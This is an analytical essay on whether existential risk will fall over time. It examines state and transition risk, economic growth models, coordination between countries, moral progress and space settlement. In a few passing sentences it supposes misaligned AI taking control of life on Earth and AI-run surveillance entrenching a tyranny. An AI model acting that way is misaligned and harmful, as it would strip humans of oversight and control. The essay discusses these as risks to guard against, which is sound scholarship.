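The effect of technological maturity on risk depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. State risk accrues for as long as a dangerous technology or situation exists. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology, however long people then keep it. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are a state risk, because the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than by 2029. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk, because the danger comes from the change to a world with AI systems, and a slower change does not generally increase it.

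Nuclear weapons have carried both a one-time risk and a continuing one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this and ended whatever risk there was. That risk may not have been negligible, because such calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, has continued since 1945.

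The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk today probably comes from transitions, because natural risks are typically state risks and some human-made ones are transition risks. This inference is hasty, because human-made risks can be state risks too. Nuclear arsenals and the ability to engineer pathogens stay dangerous long after their introduction.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far, to distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk depends on the level of technology, while transition risk depends on how fast that level is rising and is zero when technology stands still. The probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. This probability is above zero only if X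 is finite.

At technological maturity, technology stops changing, or almost stops, and transition risk ends. State risk then stays at whatever level the full set of technologies produces. If that level is constant and above zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually. The pessimist need not worry much if the level is one in a million per century, since humanity would last a million centuries on average, but at 1% per century it would last only about a hundred.

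#### Stopping where we are

Halting technological development would prevent dangerous new inventions, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that permanent stagnation would keep the hazard rate at today's level, making eventual catastrophe certain. Humanity would keep its present weapons and never get the defences that further progress might bring. In a later version of their paper, they object to economic models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, because those models ignore the risky technologies that already exist. Bostrom also rejects a general halt, which he thinks hardly realistic and so damaging that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce.

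The reply is a good argument against a complete halt, but it does not show that risk would be low later. A technologically mature civilization has also stopped inventing, so it too has to live with its state risk permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that existing technology carries a state risk of 1% per century, and that moving quickly to maturity carries a one-off transition risk of 15%. Stopping now gives humanity an expected 99 more centuries. If state risk at maturity is 0.01% per century, going on gives an expected 8,500. If it is still 1%, going on gives only 84, which is worse than stopping.

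The distinction between state risks and transition risks gives the pessimist a better answer to Thorstad's point that more powerful technology should mean more risk. If most of this century's 20% risk comes from a single transition, such as the introduction of very advanced AI, humanity will not face that risk again after getting through the transition. Risk could then fall steeply even if no one became wiser. It would stay low only if no comparable transition followed and the new technology did not leave a large state risk behind.

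### Whether maturity is near enough

A long perilous period would sharply reduce the value of the 10% cut, even if the final risk were as low as Shulman's. If risk stays at 20% per century throughout the period, the cut is worth 16,000v when the period lasts two centuries, 2,700v when it lasts ten, 290v when it lasts twenty, and less than half of v when it lasts fifty.

Shulman expects the change within a few centuries but gives no calculation of the date. His argument doesn't require complete technological maturity, only the defences on his list. Some of these, such as better detection of pathogens, look like improvements on existing equipment and could well arrive within a century or two. But a civilization that has these defences and is still inventing may yet invent something they cannot stop.

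The optimist therefore has one reason to expect some protection soon and another to expect dangerous discoveries to run out eventually, but the discoveries may not run out until thousands of years after the protection arrives. To stay safe in between, civilization would need defences that work against weapons nobody has yet imagined, or somebody would have to control what people invent and how they use it. Shulman's stable policies might do this, so they matter more to his case than their place at the end of the list suggests.

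Faster progress would bring the two dates closer together. It would also reduce state risk by shortening the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. It would not reduce the number of dangerous inventions still to come, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that running risky experiments at the same time may be more dangerous than running them one after another.

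## Whether richer societies would buy enough safety

Air filters, pathogen detectors and treaty inspections cost money, and a civilization that could protect itself might prefer to spend it on other things. Some economists expect people to pay much more for safety as they get richer. On their account, existential risk rises while people are rich enough to build dangerous technology but too poor to give up much for protection, then falls as they get richer still. This would explain the predicted fall without assuming that people become wiser or care more about distant generations.

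### From pollution to extinction

The argument began with pollution. Some economists have proposed that environmental damage first rises with income per head and then falls. They call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested a similar one for inequality.

*High risk, low reward* gives two reasons for the downturn. As people get richer, they benefit less from additional consumption, so they gain less from a polluting factory than poor people would. They also have more to lose if they ruin their environment. Thorstad notes that hardly anyone expects these pressures to prevent irresponsible levels of environmental harm, but he thinks they may well prevent the most extreme warming, of 10 to 20°C.

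Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk in a 2019 draft, and Thorstad criticizes the 2020 version. In the model, people work in a consumption sector or a safety sector, either making goods or doing research. Safety goods range from pollution controls to laboratory protection and nuclear treaties. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the total output of consumption goods, H is the total output of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%.

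If a society keeps the same share of its people in the safety sector, both outputs grow at the same rate. Risk then falls towards zero if β is greater than ε, and grows without limit if ε is greater than β. But a society can change the shares. Aschenbrenner assumes it does what is best for a typical person, who is impatient and has no special concern for the far future. As this person gets richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so workers and scientists move into safety.

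If ε is moderately greater than β, this shift produces an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which risk first rises and then falls towards zero. If ε is much greater than β and research quickly gets harder, no allocation of people can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a pivot to safety and finds it consistent with the data, which include people's growing use of health services. This growing use is good evidence that richer people pay more to stay alive. But patients get most of the benefit of their own treatment, while anyone who pays to prevent human extinction shares the benefit with the whole world.

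### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad ranks this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts that the model should treat consumption as the cause of risk. Consumption drives climate change because it burns fossil fuels. Pessimists, however, mostly fear misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, and those dangers grow with advances in machine learning and biology. Technology is an input to production in both sectors, so if it replaced consumption in Aschenbrenner's formula, there would be no reason to expect the original proofs to carry over.

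He also doubts that moving people into the safety sector would always increase safety. With today's technology, no amount of extra labour would stop a large asteroid, and research into deflecting asteroids might create more danger than it removed.

Finally, the model assumes that society allocates its resources optimally. Safety from extinction is a global public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it. Economic theory predicts that people will supply too little of such goods. Even the largest countries would bear only part of the loss from a global catastrophe, and each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Cognitive biases and short election cycles make this undersupply worse.

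### A model in which technology is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a new model, published in December 2024, which they believe is robust to Thorstad's criticism. In this model, A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it, so consumption C equals Ax. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by not using risky methods of production. The hazard rate is

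δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

Since α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people sacrifice more. The exponent β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces the danger. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving x divides it by four.

The model requires β to be greater than α. Suppose that technology doubles and people keep their consumption unchanged, using all the new capacity for safety. The fraction x then halves. With the simulation's values, the new technology doubles the hazard rate and the lower x cuts it to a quarter, so overall it halves. If α were 3 and β still 2, the hazard rate would double instead. When β is not greater than α, people can keep risk down only by letting consumption shrink towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as destroying civilization by other means.

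#### Why γ has to exceed 1

An imagined planner chooses x at every moment for the whole world. The planner values consumption by the formula

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls. If γ is 1, the formula becomes log C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never rises above a fixed ceiling. The planner also discounts the future, at 2% a year in the simulation, so a benefit a century away counts for only about 13% of the same benefit today.

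At first, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner starts to balance a slightly higher consumption against the extra risk it brings. The best choice then satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V,

where V is the expected discounted value of civilization's future. The left side is the gain from a small percentage rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the risk that comes with it.

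If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate must fall exponentially towards zero. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as the left side, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow for lasting survival, which requires the hazard rate to have a finite total over all future time, because the total of 1/t is infinite. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1.

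Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a value of γ above 1, and use 1.5 in the simulation. These studies observe people at present-day incomes, but the argument holds only if γ stays above 1 for people thousands of times richer.

### How slowly the danger would fade

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats its 75th year as the present. The hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. It peaks about 25 years from now at just under 0.18%. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today, of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the hazard function's settings to produce today's rate and a peak at about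 that date.

In the long run, the hazard rate falls each year by

g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. With 2% growth, this comes to 0.4% a year, so risk takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the total remaining risk comes after the peak. By my reckoning from these settings the next century would carry a risk of about 14%.

 Five hundred years from now the risk would still be about 2% per century, and it would take roughly 1,250 years to reach 0.1%.

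This decline is much slower than the one in Thorstad's time of perils model, where risk drops in a single step from 20% per century to between 1% and 0.01%. Even so, the total risk stays finite. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add nearly one percentage point to humanity's chance of lasting survival, which would have astronomical value if the future is long. A pessimist therefore needs only a slow decline, provided that the risk along the way is not too great.

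Whether it is too great depends on how high risk is today. The table shows the chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe if risk falls by 0.4% a year from now on.

| Risk today | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 78% |
| 20% over this century | 51% |
| 1% a year | 8% |
| 10% a year | less than 1 in 100 billion |

A decline at this speed would be enough for someone who accepts Thorstad's working figure of a 20% risk this century, but useless to someone who thinks the risk is near 10% a year and would otherwise stay there.

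The decline in risk also requires technology to keep growing. In the simulation, a tenfold fall in risk eventually requires a 100,000-fold rise in the level of technology, which takes almost 600 years at 2% a year. Thorstad has objected elsewhere to projecting exponential growth so far ahead, and slower growth may not be enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a condition which implies that humanity in the simulation has any chance of lasting survival only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology levelled off at a million times its level when risk peaked, risk would stay at roughly 1% per century.

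The sacrifices would also be enormous. A century after the peak, people in the simulation consume only about 30% of what they could, and after two centuries less than 10%. Their consumption still grows by about 0.8% a year, and part of the sacrifice is leaving dangerous technology unused. But people today sacrifice far less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the true sacrifice was much larger because the estimate leaves out consumption lost to regulation.

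### Whether safety is for sale

Adding technology to the hazard function answers most of Thorstad's first objection. Part of it remains because, in the formula, people can reduce the danger as far as they like by giving up consumption. This is more realistic for a risky industrial process than for knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen, which a small group could use no matter how little everyone else consumed. Some risk might therefore remain whatever people gave up, though it would matter little if it were small enough.

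Thorstad's second objection now applies to the assumption that β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption by pointing out that otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable, whatever the growth rate. That is a good reason to ignore the case where β is not greater than α when choosing how fast to grow, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true. Anyone estimating how long humanity will last has to consider both cases.

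The assumption is plausible for some dangers. If people held their consumption at today's level and put every future gain in output into air filters, protective suits and pathogen detection, they would probably become safer from pandemics even as biotechnology advanced. The assumption would be false for Bostrom's imaginary bomb made from metal and glass, because no amount of spending would protect a city from it. The model also keeps α and β constant forever, so its conclusion requires safety to remain affordable even against weapons that nobody has yet invented.

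### Many countries instead of one planner

The objection about optimal policy is the most damaging, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results depend on it. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances, and the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by the square of time. If technology grows less than linearly with time, humanity may survive forever, but if it grows faster than that, catastrophe is certain. They also cite an argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional standards, which give the distant future little weight.

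A small change to the model shows how much the public-good problem could matter. Suppose that the world consists of twenty equal countries, each of which causes a twentieth of the danger and cares only about its own people. A country that gives up consumption bears the whole cost but removes only a twentieth as much risk as the world would by making the same sacrifice together. Each country's best choice then satisfies

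C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V/20.

Risk still follows a Kuznets curve, but with the simulation's other settings unchanged, it keeps rising for more than 130 years and peaks at about 1.6% a year. The chance of lasting survival drops from 65% to about 2%, or to about 25% with five equal blocs. These countries are all rational and have enough money, and all of them would gain from an agreement to do more for safety.

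The economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction, because the benefits spread across countries and generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the existential risk Kuznets curve and note that a lack of coordination could prevent it.

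Rivalry between countries may be a bigger problem than neglect of safety. Discussing Aschenbrenner's paper on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however much they consume. Getting richer is supposed to reduce risk by making extra consumption less attractive, but this doesn't reduce the fear of conquest, so it may have little effect on an arms race.

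The same difficulty arises between companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Mergers, regulation of resources and binding commitments also improve the model's outcome in some cases.

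### Paying for safety during a transition

The model so far covers only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk. To do this, they multiply the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, an experiment is equally dangerous whether it happens alone or alongside others, so faster progress doesn't change the total risk if policy stays the same. If ζ is above 1, doing many experiments at once is more dangerous.

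A planner can still produce a Kuznets curve, but β now has to exceed α + ζ. Once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration in progress lowers total risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. This limit is generous partly because of the assumption that a single sacrifice protects against all current experiments. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is not a thorough study of transition risk.

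In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

The economist Li Gan applies this way of accounting for risk to AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The scenario covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Its figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed.

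In this scenario, the value of slowing down depends on how productive safety research is. If it is as productive as the group's judgements imply, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches the 18 months to 30 by limiting capability research raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous system. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so the uncertainty about β extends to a technology that many pessimists regard as the main danger.

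The scenario also shows why growing wealth may come too late. At 2% growth, income rises by only about 3% in 18 months, which would hardly change what people are willing to pay for safety. If most of the risk falls in such a short period, people will have to pay for safety at roughly their present level of wealth, unless AI makes them much richer first.

In the growth models, societies devote more to safety as they get richer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead finds that the laboratory should usually devote more computing power to safety early, relative to what it devotes to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. The danger also ends with the 18 months, and the rate of learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, so having more computing power later does not speed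 up learning. With a safety budget that takes about two months' worth of services from customers, early safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

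## Whether wisdom and moral progress would reduce the risk

In the economic models, people buy more safety because they get richer, while their values stay the same. The argument from wisdom is that people will change. On this view, humanity is in danger because its power has grown faster than its wisdom, and the danger will pass once wisdom catches up. Sagan wrote that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and warned that if people keep gaining power without wisdom, they will surely destroy themselves.

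In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. On that scale, a four-year election cycle is like four hours of a person's life, so a politician who looks three elections ahead is planning for half a day.

Comparing humanity to an adolescent describes the danger well but gives no reason to expect it to pass, because adolescents usually grow up and no known process makes a species do the same. Ord thinks that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He puts existential risk at about 1% in the last century and one in six in this one, a roughly seventeenfold increase, even though people founded the United Nations and negotiated the first nuclear arms treaties in the meantime.

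### What growing wiser would mean

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks and abstract probabilities. *High risk, low reward* accepts this hope as reasonable, but argues that such moderate and familiar trends could not reduce risk manyfold. Thorstad also notes that Bostrom attributes the hope to an optimist, and that even this optimist does not expect greater sanity alone to end the danger.

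In his more ambitious version, Ord treats humanity as a single agent that can acquire civilizational virtues, such as prudence, patience, compassion, stewardship and unity. A group can have traits that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, examines whether this idea makes sense. A naval crew can navigate a large ship even though no single sailor could, and an institution's procedures can likewise make a group behave better than its members would separately. Sandberg discusses an account by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, in which a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. A market that makes everyone prosperous would not qualify, because the traders are not aiming at general prosperity.

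Sandberg concludes that civilizations can have virtues in principle, though he allows that humanity may not yet be coordinated enough to count as one civilization. For existential risk, people's motives for acting safely matter less than how reliably they do it, so an arrangement that kept everyone safe through self-interest would work just as well as virtue.

Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what becoming wise means, why wisdom should grow dramatically, or how it would quickly reduce risk by a very large amount. The list of virtues partly answers the first question. Thorstad looks at unity and patience to see whether the other two have answers. The risk would have to fall 200-fold, from 20% per century to 0.1%.

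### Unity

A national government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm that a global catastrophe would do, while a united humanity would count all of it. Thorstad argues that uniting could make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times as important to the decision-maker, because many nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people. He calls a twentyfold increase "nothing to sneeze at", but it is far less than the pessimist needs.

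The population figure is wrong, since only India and China have as much as 5% of the world's population. Global unity would multiply the constituency of India or China by about six, of the United States by about 24 and of the United Kingdom by about 120. This would change the ceiling but not remove it.

A more serious problem is that the figure measures how much more a united government would care, which may be very different from how far the risk would fall. If every extra billion dollars spent on safety halves the risk, a government that cares twenty times as much will spend about four billion more, and the risk will fall twentyfold, as Thorstad's argument suggests. But a single measure might instead cost 10 billion dollars, remove 99% of the risk, and bring benefits worth 40 billion, shared equally among twenty countries. Each country would gain only two billion, so none would pay for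 the measure alone, but a united world would, and the risk would fall a hundredfold.

The twenty-country version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports the same conclusion. In it, a single planner who counts everyone cares twenty times as much about survival as each separate country does, and this raises the chance of lasting survival from about 2% to 65%.

Unity could also remove dangers in ways other than increasing the number of people each government cares about. If the world consisted of two hostile countries of equal size, merging them would only double that number, but it would end their arms race.

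Ord, however, told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk. Even if peace had the same effect in every later century, it would be worth only five-ninths of a century on the Simple Model. His estimate suggests that peace alone would leave most of the risk in place, though it does not cover everything unity might do, such as ending races between AI developers or getting countries to share the cost of safety.

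A united world might also become a permanent tyranny. In his 2020 talk, Ord imagines a totalitarian world regime that lasts only twenty years at first. It uses that time to put surveillance in every room, with AI to pick out suspicious behaviour. This keeps it in power for another hundred years, and by then it has even better technology for staying there. Thorstad's twentyfold ceiling therefore fails, but nobody has shown that unity would reduce total risk by a factor of close to 200.

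### Patience

Thorstad considers humanity more patient when its systems of government give more weight to future people. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies or commissioners for future generations. Ord suggested to Fitch that the US Senate or the House of Lords could reserve seats for representatives of people not yet born, who cannot vote but make up most of the people affected by today's decisions.

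*High risk, low reward* accepts that reforms like these have made governments take climate change more seriously. But the pessimist needs a largely impatient population to make great sacrifices mainly for the far future, and Thorstad thinks voters might reasonably reject a government much more patient than they are. The sacrifices could be large. According to NTI, a nuclear security organization, Ord proposed at a seminar that the world start by committing 1% of its output to reducing existential risk, thousands of times what he thinks it spent in 2020.

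Voters would not need unusual patience to support much of this spending, though. A 20% risk this century threatens today's voters and their children, who have ordinary reasons to want it lower. Voters also tolerate constitutions that stop them from getting what they want immediately.

Patience matters more as the risk falls. At 0.01% per century, the annual risk is one in a million, or about 8,000 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people, compared with more than a million deaths a year from road accidents. People who cared only about their own generation would have little reason to reduce the risk further, and might let existing precautions lapse. So Thorstad's objection is strongest against the claim that risk will stay very low.

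#### Whether fear makes people patient

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people are likely to become less farsighted once they understand the danger.

In their model, an individual dies with constant probability m in each period, and humanity dies out with constant probability M. For simplicity, the model leaves out every other reason to prefer the present. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit one period away by (1 − m)(1 − M), the chance of being alive to enjoy it. If the population size is constant, a person who cares about descendants as much as about themselves multiplies it only by 1 − M, because children replace the people who die. Having children doesn't protect against extinction, so a higher M makes both people less patient.

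Growiec and Prettner infer from this that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. But nobody in their model chooses how much to spend on safety, so the inference rests on the discount rate alone. On the Simple Model, removing a tenth of the risk has the same value however high the risk is. If the danger is temporary, a higher present risk can strengthen the incentive.

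Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and become more patient again. This exception is very large because hardly anyone would pay for a safety measure they expected to fail.

The effect on patience is also small unless the risk is extreme. A 20% risk per century adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to the discount rate. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and economic models that typically use about 5%. A risk of 10% a year would reduce the value of a benefit ten years away to about 35% of what it would be without the risk.

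In the model, perceived risk is what matters. Growiec and Prettner think governments currently act as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. If so, fear of extinction cannot explain governments' impatience today, though it might make them more impatient if they came to accept the danger.

### Existential security and its institutions

Ord explains most fully how a wiser humanity would lower risk when he describes existential security, which he calls "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (*The Precipice*, quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), he compares dealing with present dangers to putting out fires, and building lasting safeguards to setting up fire brigades and writing safety codes.

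Ord thinks of the total risk over humanity's future as a nonrenewable budget. If risk fell to 1% per century and then kept falling by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

This kind of decline makes the wisdom argument less demanding than Thorstad suggests. If risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each century, it takes about 5,000 years to reach 0.1%, roughly as long as people have had writing. Yet humanity still has about a 12% chance of lasting survival. In Thorstad's table, a perilous period of 50 centuries looks hopeless because risk stays at 20% throughout. Wisdom could therefore grow gradually rather than dramatically within a few centuries, but it would have to keep growing for thousands of years.

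Ord argues that reducing the risk need not take more and more effort, because better knowledge of the risks, or a good institution for managing them, keeps helping in later centuries. That seems right for knowledge, as long as people preserve it. But institutions need constant upkeep, and later generations can neglect or abolish them.

In his 2022 essay, Ord describes what an international institution for existential security would need. It would have to forecast dangers early enough for people to avoid them or prepare. Both the public and the elites of many countries would have to trust it. For this, he suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which sets out the scientific consensus openly with input from all nations. The institution would also have to coordinate countries that share the burden unequally, and its members would have to give up some sovereignty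 and stay committed for a very long time.

Existing arrangements fall well short of this. Writing for the United Nations in 2020, Ord warned that countries may never catch up with technology if they negotiate a separate agreement for each new risk, decades after it becomes prominent. The Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. National leaders tend to see existential risk as too big for them, but have not made any international body responsible for it.

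Humanity could clearly do better than that at little cost. But Ord does not estimate how much his proposed institution would lower the risk, so he answers only part of Thorstad's third question. He shows how wisdom could reduce risk, but not that the reduction would be large enough.

Ord also has to explain where the commitment would come from. He says there is not enough of it now, but points out that countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War, and thinks new crises could make a stronger institution seem inevitable. Humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, so the lesson would have to come from a smaller disaster. The COVID-19 pandemic was one, but UNDP's *Human Development Report 2021/2022* (2022), which contains Ord's essay, describes growing polarization and worsening democratic backsliding in the years around it.

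*To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a commentary on the essay, objects that Ord relies too much on global institutions. It argues that trust has to be built from communities upwards, because political elites cannot create enough legitimacy on their own. This is a fair point about how global institutions might win support, but local trust alone would not settle a dispute between nuclear powers.

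Ord cites national constitutions to show that people can build constraints that last for hundreds of years. A steady decline in risk from 20% would require constraints that last for thousands of years, which is longer than people have managed to enforce rules, though AI might be able to.

### Whether moral progress would last

Ord told Fitch that people need to accept soon that future people matter as much as people alive today. People have widened their moral concern before. Slavery was legal in many societies for thousands of years, and today no country's law allows one person to own another. This is good evidence that large moral changes can happen and spread across the world.

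But the people who gained most from abolition were alive at the time, and many of them resisted, escaped or campaigned, which future people cannot do. Concern for the environment is a closer precedent. Sandberg quotes the writer Stewart Brand's remark that "Environmentalism teaches patience", because its problems take decades or centuries to solve. But cleaner air and water also benefit the people who pay for them.

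The cut in nuclear arsenals that began in the late 1980s is probably the best example of concern for humanity's survival reducing existential risk. In his essay for the United Nations, Ord attributes it partly to fear of nuclear winter, which both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said had weighed heavily on them. This shows that understanding a danger can change policy within a few years. It also shows how much can depend on who is in office, and later leaders could build the arsenals up again.

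Bostrom expects greater benevolence to help little against weapons that a few people could use, because moral progress would have to reach almost everyone to protect against them.

Wisdom and moral progress would also have to last. Sandberg defines a civilizational virtue as an acquired trait, which a civilization can learn or turn away from. UNDP reports that after the pandemic began, its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, fell two years in a row for the first time. That was a small setback by historical standards, but the risk can stay very low only if larger setbacks are rare.

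## Whether settling space would protect humanity

If people lived on many worlds, humanity might survive without becoming any wiser. A settlement could destroy itself through carelessness or bad luck, and people from other settlements could later resettle its world.

### The insurance argument

Sagan introduced the time of perils and immediately concluded that every surviving civilization has to become spacefaring "for the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive". The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends the same view in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), and Elon Musk has given it as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. Settlements would also differ in their values and governments, so a political disaster on one planet might spare the rest.

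Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of destruction per century, independently of the others. A civilization with two settlements then has a 1% chance of losing both in the same century, and one with six has a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all. In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025), Ord pointed out that the number of settlements need only grow logarithmically for humanity to have some chance of surviving forever. In this example, adding two settlements each time civilization became ten times older would be enough.

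Settling space would explain both why risk would fall and why it would stay low, which few other proposed causes do. But the calculation works only if settlements fail independently.

### Natural and human-made disasters

Thorstad accepts that settlement would protect people well against natural disasters, because an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century, out of a total risk of one in six. Settlement might also help against climate change, for which *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate of one in a thousand. Removing both dangers would lower the risk per century from 16.67% to about 16.56%. If the remaining risk persisted, humanity could expect to last about four years longer.

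Natural risk becomes important once people have dealt with the risks they create themselves. If natural risk were one in ten thousand per century, humanity would last about a million years on average, a thousandth of the time the Earth should stay habitable. Even the one-in-a-million chance per century of a fatal asteroid impact, which Ćirković also cites, comes to about ten such impacts in a billion years. Settlement, or at least extensive space technology, is therefore probably necessary for the very long futures that make survival look so valuable, though it would not necessarily end the present danger.

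To reduce existential risk sharply, settling space would have to protect people from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a machine that had taken control of all life on Earth. He also suspects that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could also get it to another planet.

His point about pathogens is the weaker of the two. A pathogen would have to be carried to Mars, and the trip takes months with present rockets, so most infected travellers would fall ill on the way. To kill the colonists, a pathogen would have to spread long before it made anyone ill, or somebody would have to deliver it on purpose. Both are possible, but each additional settled world would make the attack harder.

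Distance gives much less protection against AI, which can travel as information at the speed of light. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Rendall quotes, Ord writes that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. He considers the risk from misaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets, and concludes that settling space would not be enough to eliminate existential risk.

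#### An illustration

The figures in this example are only for illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance per century of a shared catastrophe, which destroys every settlement at once. Each settlement also has a 7% chance of a local catastrophe, independently of the others. With one settlement, the total risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.93 = 16.3%,

which is close to Ord's one in six. With two settlements it is

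1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.07^2) = 10.4%.

A third settlement lowers the risk to 10.03%, and no number of settlements can bring it below 10%. The second settlement therefore provides nearly all the protection that settling space can offer. It raises humanity's expected future from about five centuries to nearly nine, a large gain but not an astronomical one.

### How long the protection would take

Greater distances might keep some catastrophes local. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilization many light-years across could have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another star. Thorstad accepts this, but he thinks settlement on that scale is many millennia away. If risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in 800 of surviving for 30 centuries.

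Interstellar travel might begin sooner than that. JordanStone cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus with a median date of 2248 for the first mission to carry people to another star. But a single mission would do little to protect humanity, and its settlers might take centuries to become self-sufficient. More advanced AI could make interstellar travel possible considerably sooner, though it would also bring forward the danger that pessimists fear most.

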